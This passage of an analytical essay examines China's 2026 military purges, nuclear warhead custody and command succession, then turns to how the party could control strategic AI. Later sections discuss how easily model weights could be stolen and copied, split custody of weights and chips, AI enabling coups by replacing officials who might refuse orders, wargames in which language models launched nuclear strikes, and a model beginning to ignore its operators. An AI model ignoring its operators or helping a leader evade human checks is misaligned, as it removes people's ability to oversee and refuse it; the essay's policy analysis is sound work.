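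The official charges do not mention nuclear secrets. In January the army's newspaper accused Zhang and Liu of trampling on the chairman responsibility system. In September Xinhua's Chinese-language statement accused them of forming cliques, disloyalty to the party, taking huge payments for promotions, accepting gifts, neglecting party discipline, and failing to control their relatives and staff. It said they were suspected of serious crimes in office and that military prosecutors would take over the case. Two days later the army's newspaper said they had done enormous damage to combat effectiveness, but it did not mention a leak either.

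This silence is only weak evidence that Zhang is innocent of spying, because a government that had lost nuclear secrets would not want to publicize it. Xinhua's statement also mentions dereliction of duty, and China's criminal code puts leaking state secrets in its chapter on dereliction. But giving secrets to a foreign power is a separate crime against national security, which Xinhua does not allege.

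Zhang had the opportunity to pass on secrets, since he used to run the department in charge of weapons development. But the Journal's sources described what officers heard at a briefing, and the leadership had a motive to make the case against a respected general sound as bad as possible. The report is therefore poor evidence that the accusation is true, though it is good evidence that someone made it. A conviction for supplying secrets to a foreign state would officially confirm the accusation, but the trial will probably be secret.

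### Nobody came to the generals' defence

The case that party control works rests mainly on how easily Zhang was removed. He was the PLA's most senior officer with combat experience, having fought in the 1979 border war with Vietnam, and his father had been a close friend of Xi's father. He had also been a CMC vice chairman since 2017, which gave him time to put allies in important posts. Zhang was the general best placed to use troops to protect himself, but no credible account describes a unit moving to help him. By contrast, Wang Enmao reportedly threatened to seize the nuclear test base in 1967, and Lin Biao fled by air in 1971.

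The armed forces also kept working, and the submarine missile test of July 2026 went ahead while Zhang was under investigation. Ruby Osman, an analyst at the Tony Blair Institute in London, told The Straits Times that the PLA had kept the turmoil from disrupting routine operations, though she thought more complex operations would suffer. The Central Committee was more confident, declaring in October that serious dangers hidden in the military "have been removed", according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026).

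Investigators usually detain officers one at a time and without warning, which requires investigators, guards and the officers' own staffs to obey the party. That obedience is an achievement for a party founded when warlords controlled much of China. But peacetime arrests don't show whom a missile brigade would obey if it received conflicting orders in a war.

### The men Xi chose

Wang Houbin's career is the clearest sign that the party struggles to choose reliable officers. Xi sent him to clean up the Rocket Force after its leaders had failed, and the party expelled him 27 months later. The cases of the two former directors of the CMC General Office are nearly as clear a sign, because that office serves the chairman. One of the directors, Zhong Shaojun, had worked for Xi since Xi ran Zhejiang province in the 2000s.

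Bad luck is unlikely to explain the number of failures. If good vetting leaves one senior officer in ten corrupt, and one officer's corruption is unrelated to another's, the chance that at least five of six are corrupt is about one in 18,000. For that chance to reach 50 percent, about three-quarters of the officers who passed the vetting would have to be corrupt.

In reality, the cases were almost certainly connected. A vice chairman who sells promotions fills the ranks below him with people who paid, so his fall exposes them too. That makes the run of expulsions less improbable, but it is still a concern for nuclear command. Separate custody depends on the depot and the launch units staying independent of each other, and commanders who owe their posts to the same patron are less independent than they appear on an organisation chart.

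The party's own charges weaken its claim to have kept control. If Zhang sold promotions and built a clique, then political departments, party committees and inspectors failed to stop the second-ranking man in the armed forces. If the charges are exaggerated, the vetting may have been better than it looks, but then Xi removed his most experienced commander for some other reason.

Late detection is still better than none, and the crackdown may have scared many officers into honesty. Xi also keeps replacing the investigators. In July he promoted Zhang Shuguang to general as the military's new anti-corruption chief, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China's army* (2026). But investigators who answer to Xi can only watch officers after he has chosen them, and they depend on his willingness to hear bad news about his favourites.

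### A commission of two

The handling of Zhang's case also suggests that power has moved from the party to Xi personally. Xinhua says that a CMC executive meeting considered the expulsions before the Politburo did. Apart from the two accused, the commission's only remaining members were Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who had been the military's chief anti-corruption official when the investigation began. Unless other people attended, only Xi and a man he had promoted took part in the commission's collective decision.

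The Politburo, which Xi leads, then approved the result, and the Central Committee ratified it five weeks later. Each body did what the rules require, but it is hard to find a step where someone independent of Xi could have stopped the process. Tian Shichen, a former defence ministry official who runs a Chinese think tank, rejects the idea that Xi has gathered personal power and told The Straits Times that the army's basic principle has always been the party's absolute leadership. Char said whoever controls the PLA controls the party, which reverses Mao's rule that the party commands the gun.

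Tian and Char could both be right about the same events, because as long as Xi leads the party unopposed, obeying him is the same as obeying the party. The two would differ only if the other leaders tried to overrule or replace him. Mao was in a similar position during the Cultural Revolution.

The evidence so far is consistent with Xi being able to remove any officer he likes, being bad at picking officers who stay acceptable to him, and having shrunk the bodies that used to share his military authority. The claim about picking officers has the best support because it holds whether the generals he removed were corrupt or merely out of favour.

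Some future events would help to separate the explanations:

- If the officers promoted in 2026 are still in their posts in 2030, the purge probably did fix something. If they fall as fast as Wang Houbin did, the party still can't select or monitor its commanders.
- The 2027 congress could fill the CMC with experienced commanders who have standing of their own, which would make it a working committee again. A commission that stays at two or three, or that consists of Xi's former aides and discipline officials, would point to personal rule.
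- Detailed trial evidence, such as dates, payments and the names of officers who bought posts, would make corruption a more convincing motive. Vague charges of disloyalty fit a struggle over power better.
- A credible account of the Politburo changing one of Xi's military decisions would count heavily against personal rule. The lack of such accounts means little, because its debates are secret.

### Who would tell Xi he was wrong?

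The Politburo Standing Committee, which probably shares nuclear decisions with the CMC, still has seven members, but all except Xi are civilians without a seat on the commission. In 2022 they could have consulted six officers on the commission, including one who had fought in a war and another who ran the joint staff. The only officer left on it is Zhang Shengmin. He spent much of his career as a political officer in the missile force, but Lin Ying-yu of Tamkang University in Taiwan told Radio Free Asia that he is a discipline official, not a commander who directs battles.

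An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this could matter in a false alarm. If each of six officers has a 30% chance of catching the error and speaking up, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one catches it and speaks up is 88%. With only one officer, the chance is 30%, or 15% if the purges have made him half as willing to contradict Xi.

Other officers would be in the room or on the telephone, so the real loss is smaller than this. An acting department chief can warn the chairman about a faulty radar reading, just as a CMC member can. But he has less standing, his job is not secure, and he has watched the party punish dozens of his superiors. He might pass on doubtful data without comment, leaving Xi to interpret it in the few minutes that launch on warning allows. Fear could also make officers hide broken equipment, so Xi might believe he has more working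 missiles than he does.

Having fewer advisers does help control in one way. A clique of generals can't use the commission to push Xi towards war or to act without his knowledge if they are not on it.

### If Xi could not act

China has no public rule for who takes over nuclear command if the chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC) dies or is unconscious. Under the state constitution, the vice president succeeds a president who leaves office early, but the constitution has no such provision for the CMC chairman. Between the legislature's annual sessions, its standing committee can appoint other members of the commission, but only if the chairman nominates them, so nobody could use that procedure to rebuild the commission if Xi were in a coma.

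The Central Committee chooses the party's CMC, and its members need time to assemble. In October, 162 full members and 117 alternates came to Beijing. This process is reasonable for choosing a chairman after a death in peacetime but useless during a nuclear attack.

Until January 2026, Zhang Youxia was the obvious stand-in for Xi. He was the senior vice chairman, sat on the Politburo and knew how to run a war. Zhang Shengmin has had the first two qualifications only since October's meeting, and the need for a stand-in may be one reason he was promoted. He could probably keep the army running for a few days, but no published rule authorizes him to order a nuclear strike. The six remaining members of the Standing Committee might claim that right, and a missile base could receive conflicting orders from them and him. Lin Biao's alert in 1969 caused similar confusion even though Mao was alive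 and well.

Leaders may have secretly agreed on a successor or placed sealed instructions in a bunker, and a nuclear state that had made no such arrangement would be remarkably careless. But officers who have never heard of an arrangement have no reason to trust an order that relies on it. Distrust also makes an arrangement harder to set up, because whoever holds the sealed instructions becomes a potential rival. An enemy who believes that only one man can order retaliation has more reason to try to kill him at the start of a war.

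### Does distrust keep the warheads in the mountain?

Kristensen and colleagues infer from the purges that China is unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times. This is plausible because a leader who has lost faith in four successive Rocket Force commanders would hesitate to give their brigades complete nuclear weapons, especially if the missiles or silos might be faulty.

It is still an inference from Xi's supposed state of mind, and no document or official supports it. The wording is also imprecise, since the military already holds the warheads. Base 67 belongs to the Rocket Force, and its officers answer to the same headquarters from which the purge has repeatedly removed leaders. If Xi distrusts that headquarters, keeping the warheads at Taibai only partly protects him.

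The reported loading of silos is weak evidence the other way. If the Pentagon is right, the Rocket Force kept filling silos, or at least kept them filled, while Xi was dismissing its commanders, and the purge did not stop the force from becoming more ready. But loading missiles without warheads requires little trust in commanders. Xi could approve the loading to improve readiness while refusing to release the warheads for the same reason he dismissed the generals.

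Submarines complicate the inference. If they do carry warheads on patrol, Xi has left complete nuclear weapons with crews at sea during the largest purge in half a century, and distrust has not been enough to make him remove them. He may have thought armed patrols worth the risk, or he may trust the locks more than the officers.

The purges could even lead Xi to release warheads for land-based missiles from storage sooner. Once he has replaced the old commanders with men he considers loyal, he may feel freer to put some missiles on constant alert, and better locks would reduce his need to trust anyone at the launch site. For now, distrust is a good reason to expect these warheads to stay in storage, but a few appointments at the 2027 congress could end that distrust.

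## What does this record imply for party control of strategic AI?

In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such statement by the two countries, according to the German broadcaster DW. The statement rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself but allows AI almost everywhere else in nuclear command. It also does not cover strategic AI more broadly, meaning systems capable enough to affect the balance of power between or within states.

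### The pledge on nuclear decisions

Two months earlier, about 60 of the 100 countries at a summit on military AI in Seoul had promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but China did not sign. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that the White House said Beijing had refused to commit to leaving nuclear decisions to humans. The statement with Biden was therefore a change of position, at least towards Washington.

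China's wording has varied since. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China called for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" and did not single out nuclear ones. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, reads this as a return to the vaguer language China used at the United Nations in 2021, and thinks the policy could change again. But two months after her study appeared, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated the 2024 wording in its treaty report. This is modest reassurance, because the ministry put the sentence in a passage about diplomacy, as something the two presidents had affirmed, and did not mention AI in its paragraph on how China commands its nuclear forces.

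After Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must be involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but other governments will find it hard to hold China to a promise that it has not itself published.

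In its 2026 treaty report, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for both "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions, while China has promised human control only over the decision. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* found no agreed definition of these terms as of July 2026, so even the broader American pledge is open to interpretation.

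The difference matters most for early warning. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, and that an AI system detects 99% of real attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 9%, because false alarms are about ten times as common as attacks. A leader who has four minutes to decide and has heard that the system catches 99% of attacks could easily assume that an attack is almost certain. If he then ordered a launch, China would still have kept its promise, because a human would have made the decision.

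If a crisis raised the daily chance of attack to one in 100, the same alarm would be right about 99% of the time. A leader therefore needs people who can judge how dangerous the situation is without relying on the machine, and the shrunken CMC has fewer of them.

China's pledge of "human control" also does not require more than one human. Xi alone at a console would satisfy it as fully as a vote of the whole Politburo Standing Committee.

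### What PLA writers want from machines

*Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges* (Kania, 2019), by Elsa Kania, an American specialist on Chinese military technology, reported early signs that the PLA was exploring AI to support commanders' decisions. It was still unclear how the PLA would use AI in nuclear command. Kania thought China might adopt new tools more readily than the United States because it had fewer old systems to replace. She also noted that Chinese strategists worried more about missing a real attack than about responding to a false one. Engineers who share that worry would make a warning system more sensitive, which usually means more false alarms.

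Kania quotes a Chinese defence academic who expected combat to become too fast for the human brain, forcing people to hand much of their decision-making power to machines. A more worried writer in the armed forces' newspaper, PLA Daily (2020), warned that AI would make a first strike more tempting by shortening the time for decisions, and that a misjudgement by an automated system making strategic decisions could be devastating.

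Two teachers at the PLA's National Defense University give the clearest account of the dilemma in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025). They ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human across most tasks, could have the authority to fire weapons. Without that authority, they write, it will deter enemies much less, but with it, a machine with no stake in human life will decide who dies. They mention an American wargaming study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral starting position, and conclude that AI must remain under human control. Hu designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, so his doubts carry some weight. Their article appeared in PLA Daily but seems to have started no visible debate there.

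PLA Daily has taken the same position on human command for years. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles by keyword. Articles stating that a human commander has the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of that increase reflects greater coverage of the subject, since articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period. The consistency is still informative because the CMC, which owns the newspaper, has kept authorising the same message while buying more AI.

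In Lim's sample, arguments against letting machines decide rarely invoke the party's "absolute leadership", even though that is the PLA's standard phrase for its relationship to the party. Arguments about commanders and battlefields outnumber arguments about party control by more than 20 to one. The usual reasoning is that only a human can bear responsibility for a war. Lim warns that professional language can also serve political purposes in a party army, so the count measures how officers argue and not what they ultimately want.

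The party's insistence on absolute leadership could favour machines. A system that follows the chairman's orders exactly, takes no bribes and belongs to no clique might look more loyal than a general. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) suggests that if corruption persists at the top, leaders could use AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal officers. Lim reports that Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul made a similar argument in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026. They drew on thousands of PLA procurement requests and suggested that AI might compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

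Those requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants to buy, but not of whether the systems work. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports interest in systems that process vast amounts of open-source data to support strategic decisions. Their forecasts of what an enemy is likely to do could influence a nuclear decision days before anyone raises the alert level.

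Nouwens describes AI-enabled battlefield command as a distant prospect, partly because of unreliable data, bias and a shortage of talent. Larry Wortzel, an American analyst, told The Washington Times (2025) that the PLA's political commissars, who share authority with commanders, may also slow decisions that AI is supposed to speed up. In nuclear command that delay would be a safeguard, and if the party removed it to gain speed, it would also weaken its own system of supervision.

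Evidence that AI already has a role in China's nuclear forces is thin. Saalman lists early-warning platforms, radars and the H-6N bomber among systems with AI-supported functions, but she relies largely on technical journals, media and industry reports because the government publishes little. None of these sources shows AI in the chain that carries a launch order.

Foreign AI may strain the custody system even if China keeps its own AI away from nuclear weapons. According to Saalman's summary, a 2018 Tsinghua University report raised the concern that American AI would help find and track mobile missile launchers. If launchers and regional depots become easier to find, relying on warheads that need two days to reach them becomes riskier. China's leaders would then have more reason to fit warheads to missiles early.

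### How the party controls AI companies

The party controls AI much less directly than warheads, but it has several ways to influence the people who build AI. Two party bodies set policy at the top. The Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023, directs science policy, and the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, chaired by Xi, oversees the internet. The cyberspace commission's office is also the government's Cyberspace Administration, so, like the CMC, it has both a party and a state title.

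China's policy so far is to spread AI, whereas a custodian would restrict it. According to the translator's introduction to Rong and Hu's article, the government's August 2025 "AI+" plan calls for 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The translator adds that foreign experts generally believe Beijing is not pursuing AGI as a strategic goal, although the founder of the AI company DeepSeek has called AGI his firm's destination. Foreign experts can see little of China's defence sector, so they could have missed a military programme.

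Registration is the state's most direct control over models. Interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration if its public service could influence opinion. They also require content to uphold "core socialist values" and ban output that incites people to overthrow the political system. A developer therefore has to train and test its model for political obedience before the public can use it.

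But the measures exempt research and in-house use that does not serve the public in China, so they do not cover a powerful model that a company runs only for itself or for the army. Registration lets the party censor a product but gives it no right to hold the product or decide who inside the company may use it.

Inside companies, the party relies on its own members. The party charter calls for a branch wherever three or more full members work, and China's company law requires firms to provide the conditions for party activities. In a state-owned company, the party committee decides or discusses major matters. Under the charter, a branch in a private company mainly promotes party policy and supervises compliance with the law. A branch secretary in a private AI laboratory therefore has less formal power than a political commissar in a missile brigade, but may still have considerable influence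 because the firm depends on the state for licences, contracts and goodwill.

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had also told prominent AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The officials reportedly feared that the travellers would reveal confidential information, or that the US government would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. This resembles the treatment of people who know state secrets, although these researchers work for private firms.

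The PLA can obtain AI from those firms without running them. CSET examined 2,857 AI-related defence contract notices from 2023 and 2024, and describes a military that draws on both civilian universities and private companies. A contract gives the PLA a copy of a system or the right to use it, but the supplier normally keeps its own copy, unlike a supplier of warheads.

The controls cover policy, speech, personnel and purchasing, but none creates an equivalent of Base 67, an organisation that holds the finished weapon and can refuse to hand it over. The closest nuclear parallel is the period from 1965 to about 1980, when the weapons builders had custody of the warheads. But those builders belonged to a military commission under a marshal, while China's leading AI developers are mostly competing commercial companies.

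### Can anyone keep a model in a depot?

Rong and Hu write that AGI, unlike nuclear, biological and chemical technology, is easy to use and particularly likely to spread. The rest of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons below is inference from how warheads and AI systems work.

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computer chips can run the model. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, have published the weights of leading models for anyone to download. Developers keep other models private, at least for a time. Training a large model or running many copies at once requires a computing cluster, a data centre with many thousands of specialised chips.

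| | Warhead | Published model | Unreleased model | Large computing cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone copy it? | No, another one needs more plutonium or uranium | Yes, without limit | Yes, if they obtain the files | No, another one needs more chips |
| Can the party count it? | Yes | No | Only the copies it knows about | Yes, roughly |
| Is it idle in peacetime? | Yes, apart from tests and training | No | Often not | No |
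| Who makes it? | State weapons plants | Mostly companies | Companies, universities and perhaps the military | Companies and state bodies, partly with foreign chips |
| Can a custodian withhold it? | Yes, by storing it away from missiles | No | Yes, until someone leaks or steals it | Yes, by refusing access or cutting the power |

The party can't keep custody of an AI model once people around the world have downloaded it. Beijing can punish the company that released the model but can't recall the copies. The party could stop companies from publishing future models, but those already released would stay available, and it would have to weigh a ban against the foreign users and influence that free Chinese models have attracted.

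An unreleased model is closer to a warhead, because possession still matters, but it is much easier to steal. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer it in under 14 minutes, whereas moving a warhead by train can take two days. A stolen warhead would be missing at the depot's next inspection, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so an inventory would not detect the theft.

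A thief who has a model's weights also needs chips to run it, much as someone with a warhead needs a missile to deliver it. Keeping weights and chips under separate control is thus the best counterpart to storing warheads apart from missiles. Suppose one copy of a model needs 16 chips. A thief who can rent or buy 16 could run it, but only slowly and for a few tasks. A cluster of 100,000 chips could run 6,250 copies, enough for a large cyberattack or for automating much of a ministry's work. Controlling clusters would limit the scale of misuse, though it would not prevent all of it.

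Clusters also have physical features that a party used to guarding tunnels would understand. They fill large buildings, use a lot of electricity and depend on chips that are still scarce in China. In January 2026 a leader of Alibaba's AI team said that American laboratories had ten to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to the introduction to Rong and Hu's article. Scarcity makes the important clusters easier for Beijing to identify. But Chinese companies have also rented computing power in data centres abroad, where the party can't post guards. AsiaOne reports that Washington moved to restrict such rentals in November 2026.

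Locking up AI would also cost China more than locking up warheads. A warhead can deter enemies while stored in a mountain, but an idle computing cluster wastes an enormous investment, and a model that nobody may use adds nothing to the economy. A government that wants 90% adoption can't also keep its best AI in storage until a crisis. It could lock up a handful of military models, but the general systems they were built from would remain in daily use.

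The people who understand the technology pose a problem for control of both warheads and AI models. When the engineers at the 221 Factory split into factions in 1966, the finished warheads were at least in a separate tunnel under separate guards. But AI developers need access to their models almost every day because they keep testing and changing them. Moving an unreleased model out of the laboratory would protect it from its developers only until they next needed to update it.

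A government could still borrow parts of the Chinese nuclear system for its most dangerous models. One organisation could hold the encrypted weights, another could run the cluster, and a third could hold the key and release it only on an order it had confirmed with the top leadership. A rogue developer would then need accomplices in two other organisations. This safeguard would weaken as soon as the model started running, because weights normally have to be decrypted on the chips that run them. A model in constant use would be like a missile submarine on permanent patrol, with the weapon, launcher and crew always together.

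Even perfectly secure storage would not remove the risk that an AI system acts in ways nobody ordered. A warhead doesn't act on its own, so keeping it safe means controlling people and preventing accidents. Rong and Hu cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he has never seen something more intelligent controlled by something less intelligent. Guards and separate reporting lines don't address that worry, because they only protect a system from people.

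### Unauthorised use and authorised misuse

China's custody system protects the leader against soldiers who might use a nuclear weapon without permission, but it does not protect anyone against a dangerous order from the leader. In the October 1966 missile test, custody worked as intended, and the danger to people under the flight path came from an order that everyone involved had a duty to obey.

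Strict control of strategic AI would have the same limit, because even the best custody would only stop people other than the leader from misusing it. The consequences would be wider. A nuclear weapon is of little use for governing a country, so its authorised misuse mostly means starting or escalating a war. AI can help a government watch people, censor them, plan arrests and run the offices that carry out its decisions, so a leader could misuse it every day without going to war.

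Today even an authorised nuclear launch needs many people, from the command centre in Beijing down to the launch company and the warhead's custodians. The party trains them to obey and punishes refusal, but they can still hesitate, ask for confirmation or refuse. In October 1969, for example, an officer unsure whether Lin Biao spoke for Mao could at least have delayed while he tried to find out.

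If AI replaces some of those people, it removes their chance to refuse. Suppose an illegal order to use force against civilians must pass through ten officials, each with a 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal stops it. The order fails 65% of the time. If obedient machines replace eight of the officials, the order fails only 19% of the time. Real officials influence one another, and a leader can dismiss the first to object and try again, so the protection is weaker in practice. During the purges, for instance, no unit is known to have resisted the arrest of its generals.

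Nouwens's suggestion about disloyal officers supports the first half of this argument, that leaders have a motive to replace people they can't trust. The second half, that replacing them would weaken a check on the leaders themselves, is an inference in the Chinese nuclear case, but others have made a similar argument about AI. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group seize or keep power without the cooperation that rulers have always needed.

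Soldiers who can block a criminal order can also block a lawful one, or mutiny, and the party has tried since the 1920s to prevent this. A leader who regards every refusal as disloyalty would see no loss in handing the soldiers' work to machines. Whether it is a loss depends on how often the leader's orders are worse than his subordinates' judgement, and the Cultural Revolution gives the Chinese strong reason not to assume that this is rare.

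AI could also make a split in the leadership more dangerous. If two leaders claim to speak for the party, human officers have to choose between them, and some will wait. An AI system would obey whoever holds the passwords, or follow whatever rule its developers gave it for recognising a proper order. Those developers might also train it to favour one faction, a risk that warheads don't pose. Controlling a few technicians could then matter as much as controlling the Central Guard or the CMC's communications.

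PLA writers' insistence on human commanders is a possible barrier. If the armed forces hold to it, officers will stay in the chain of command, and some of them may use their judgement. But the position protects the commander's authority over machines and does not require him to have many subordinates. A general who commands a thousand drones with a staff of ten has the final authority and responsibility that PLA Daily demands, but far fewer people could stop him.

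### Would one controller be safer?

Concentrated control has advantages, because a single body responsible for every dangerous model can set one safety standard, notice when two projects run the same risk, and stop all of them at once. The 2020 PLA Daily article describes military AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which countries adopt unreliable systems because each fears falling behind. Rival companies within a country face a similar temptation. The party could order its companies to stop, and they would probably obey faster than American firms, which could challenge such an order in court.

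One controller would also make theft and rogue use harder. China's nuclear record is encouraging because no published account describes anyone stealing a Chinese warhead or firing one without orders in more than 60 years, despite a violent political upheaval around the plant that made them. Martial law and Zhou's personal authority helped, and separate custody probably also made theft and rogue use less likely.

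Xi runs the bodies that could hold him to account for a disaster. An American company that hides a dangerous failure has to fear regulators, courts, journalists and its own staff. Those checks often fail, and the American government may override them, but a party leader who controls the regulators, courts and newspapers faces fewer of them.

Secrecy may also make the nuclear record look better than it is. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the treaty conference in April 2026 that the country's nuclear weapons "have never had any safety or security problems". Yet the weapons plant needed martial law in 1967, and the missile force was short of warhead experts in 1991. Outsiders know about these problems only because memoirs, internal studies and veterans' petitions came to light years later, and the ministry would probably have made the same claim even if there had been a worse one.

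Hidden failures are particularly harmful for AI because engineers improve it by studying what went wrong. Lim found that PLA Daily ran 24 articles that mention data fabrication in the first half of 2026, up from six in all of 2025. Writers also discuss how bad data spoils AI. But in about 57,000 articles on AI, command or party control, he found none in which a writer connects the purges to the temptation to send false reports, and those reports to the AI systems that learn from them.

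The party has recognized half of this problem. At the end of 2025 the CMC issued disciplinary rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". But frightened officers still have good reason to report that everything works, and a decision-support system that learns from their reports would present their exaggerations to Xi as a machine's neutral estimate. Lim's argument applies most to tools that might replace the judgement of purged generals, and less to systems that rely on radar or satellite images, because those data don't come from officers' reports.

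Foreign governments face the same obstacle from outside. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards on AI at the White House in September 2026 while Trump resisted curbs. By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Satellites can photograph a new silo but can't show that a model has begun to ignore its operators. The channel will be useful for that kind of incident only if Chinese officials learn about the failure from their subordinates and choose to tell Washington.
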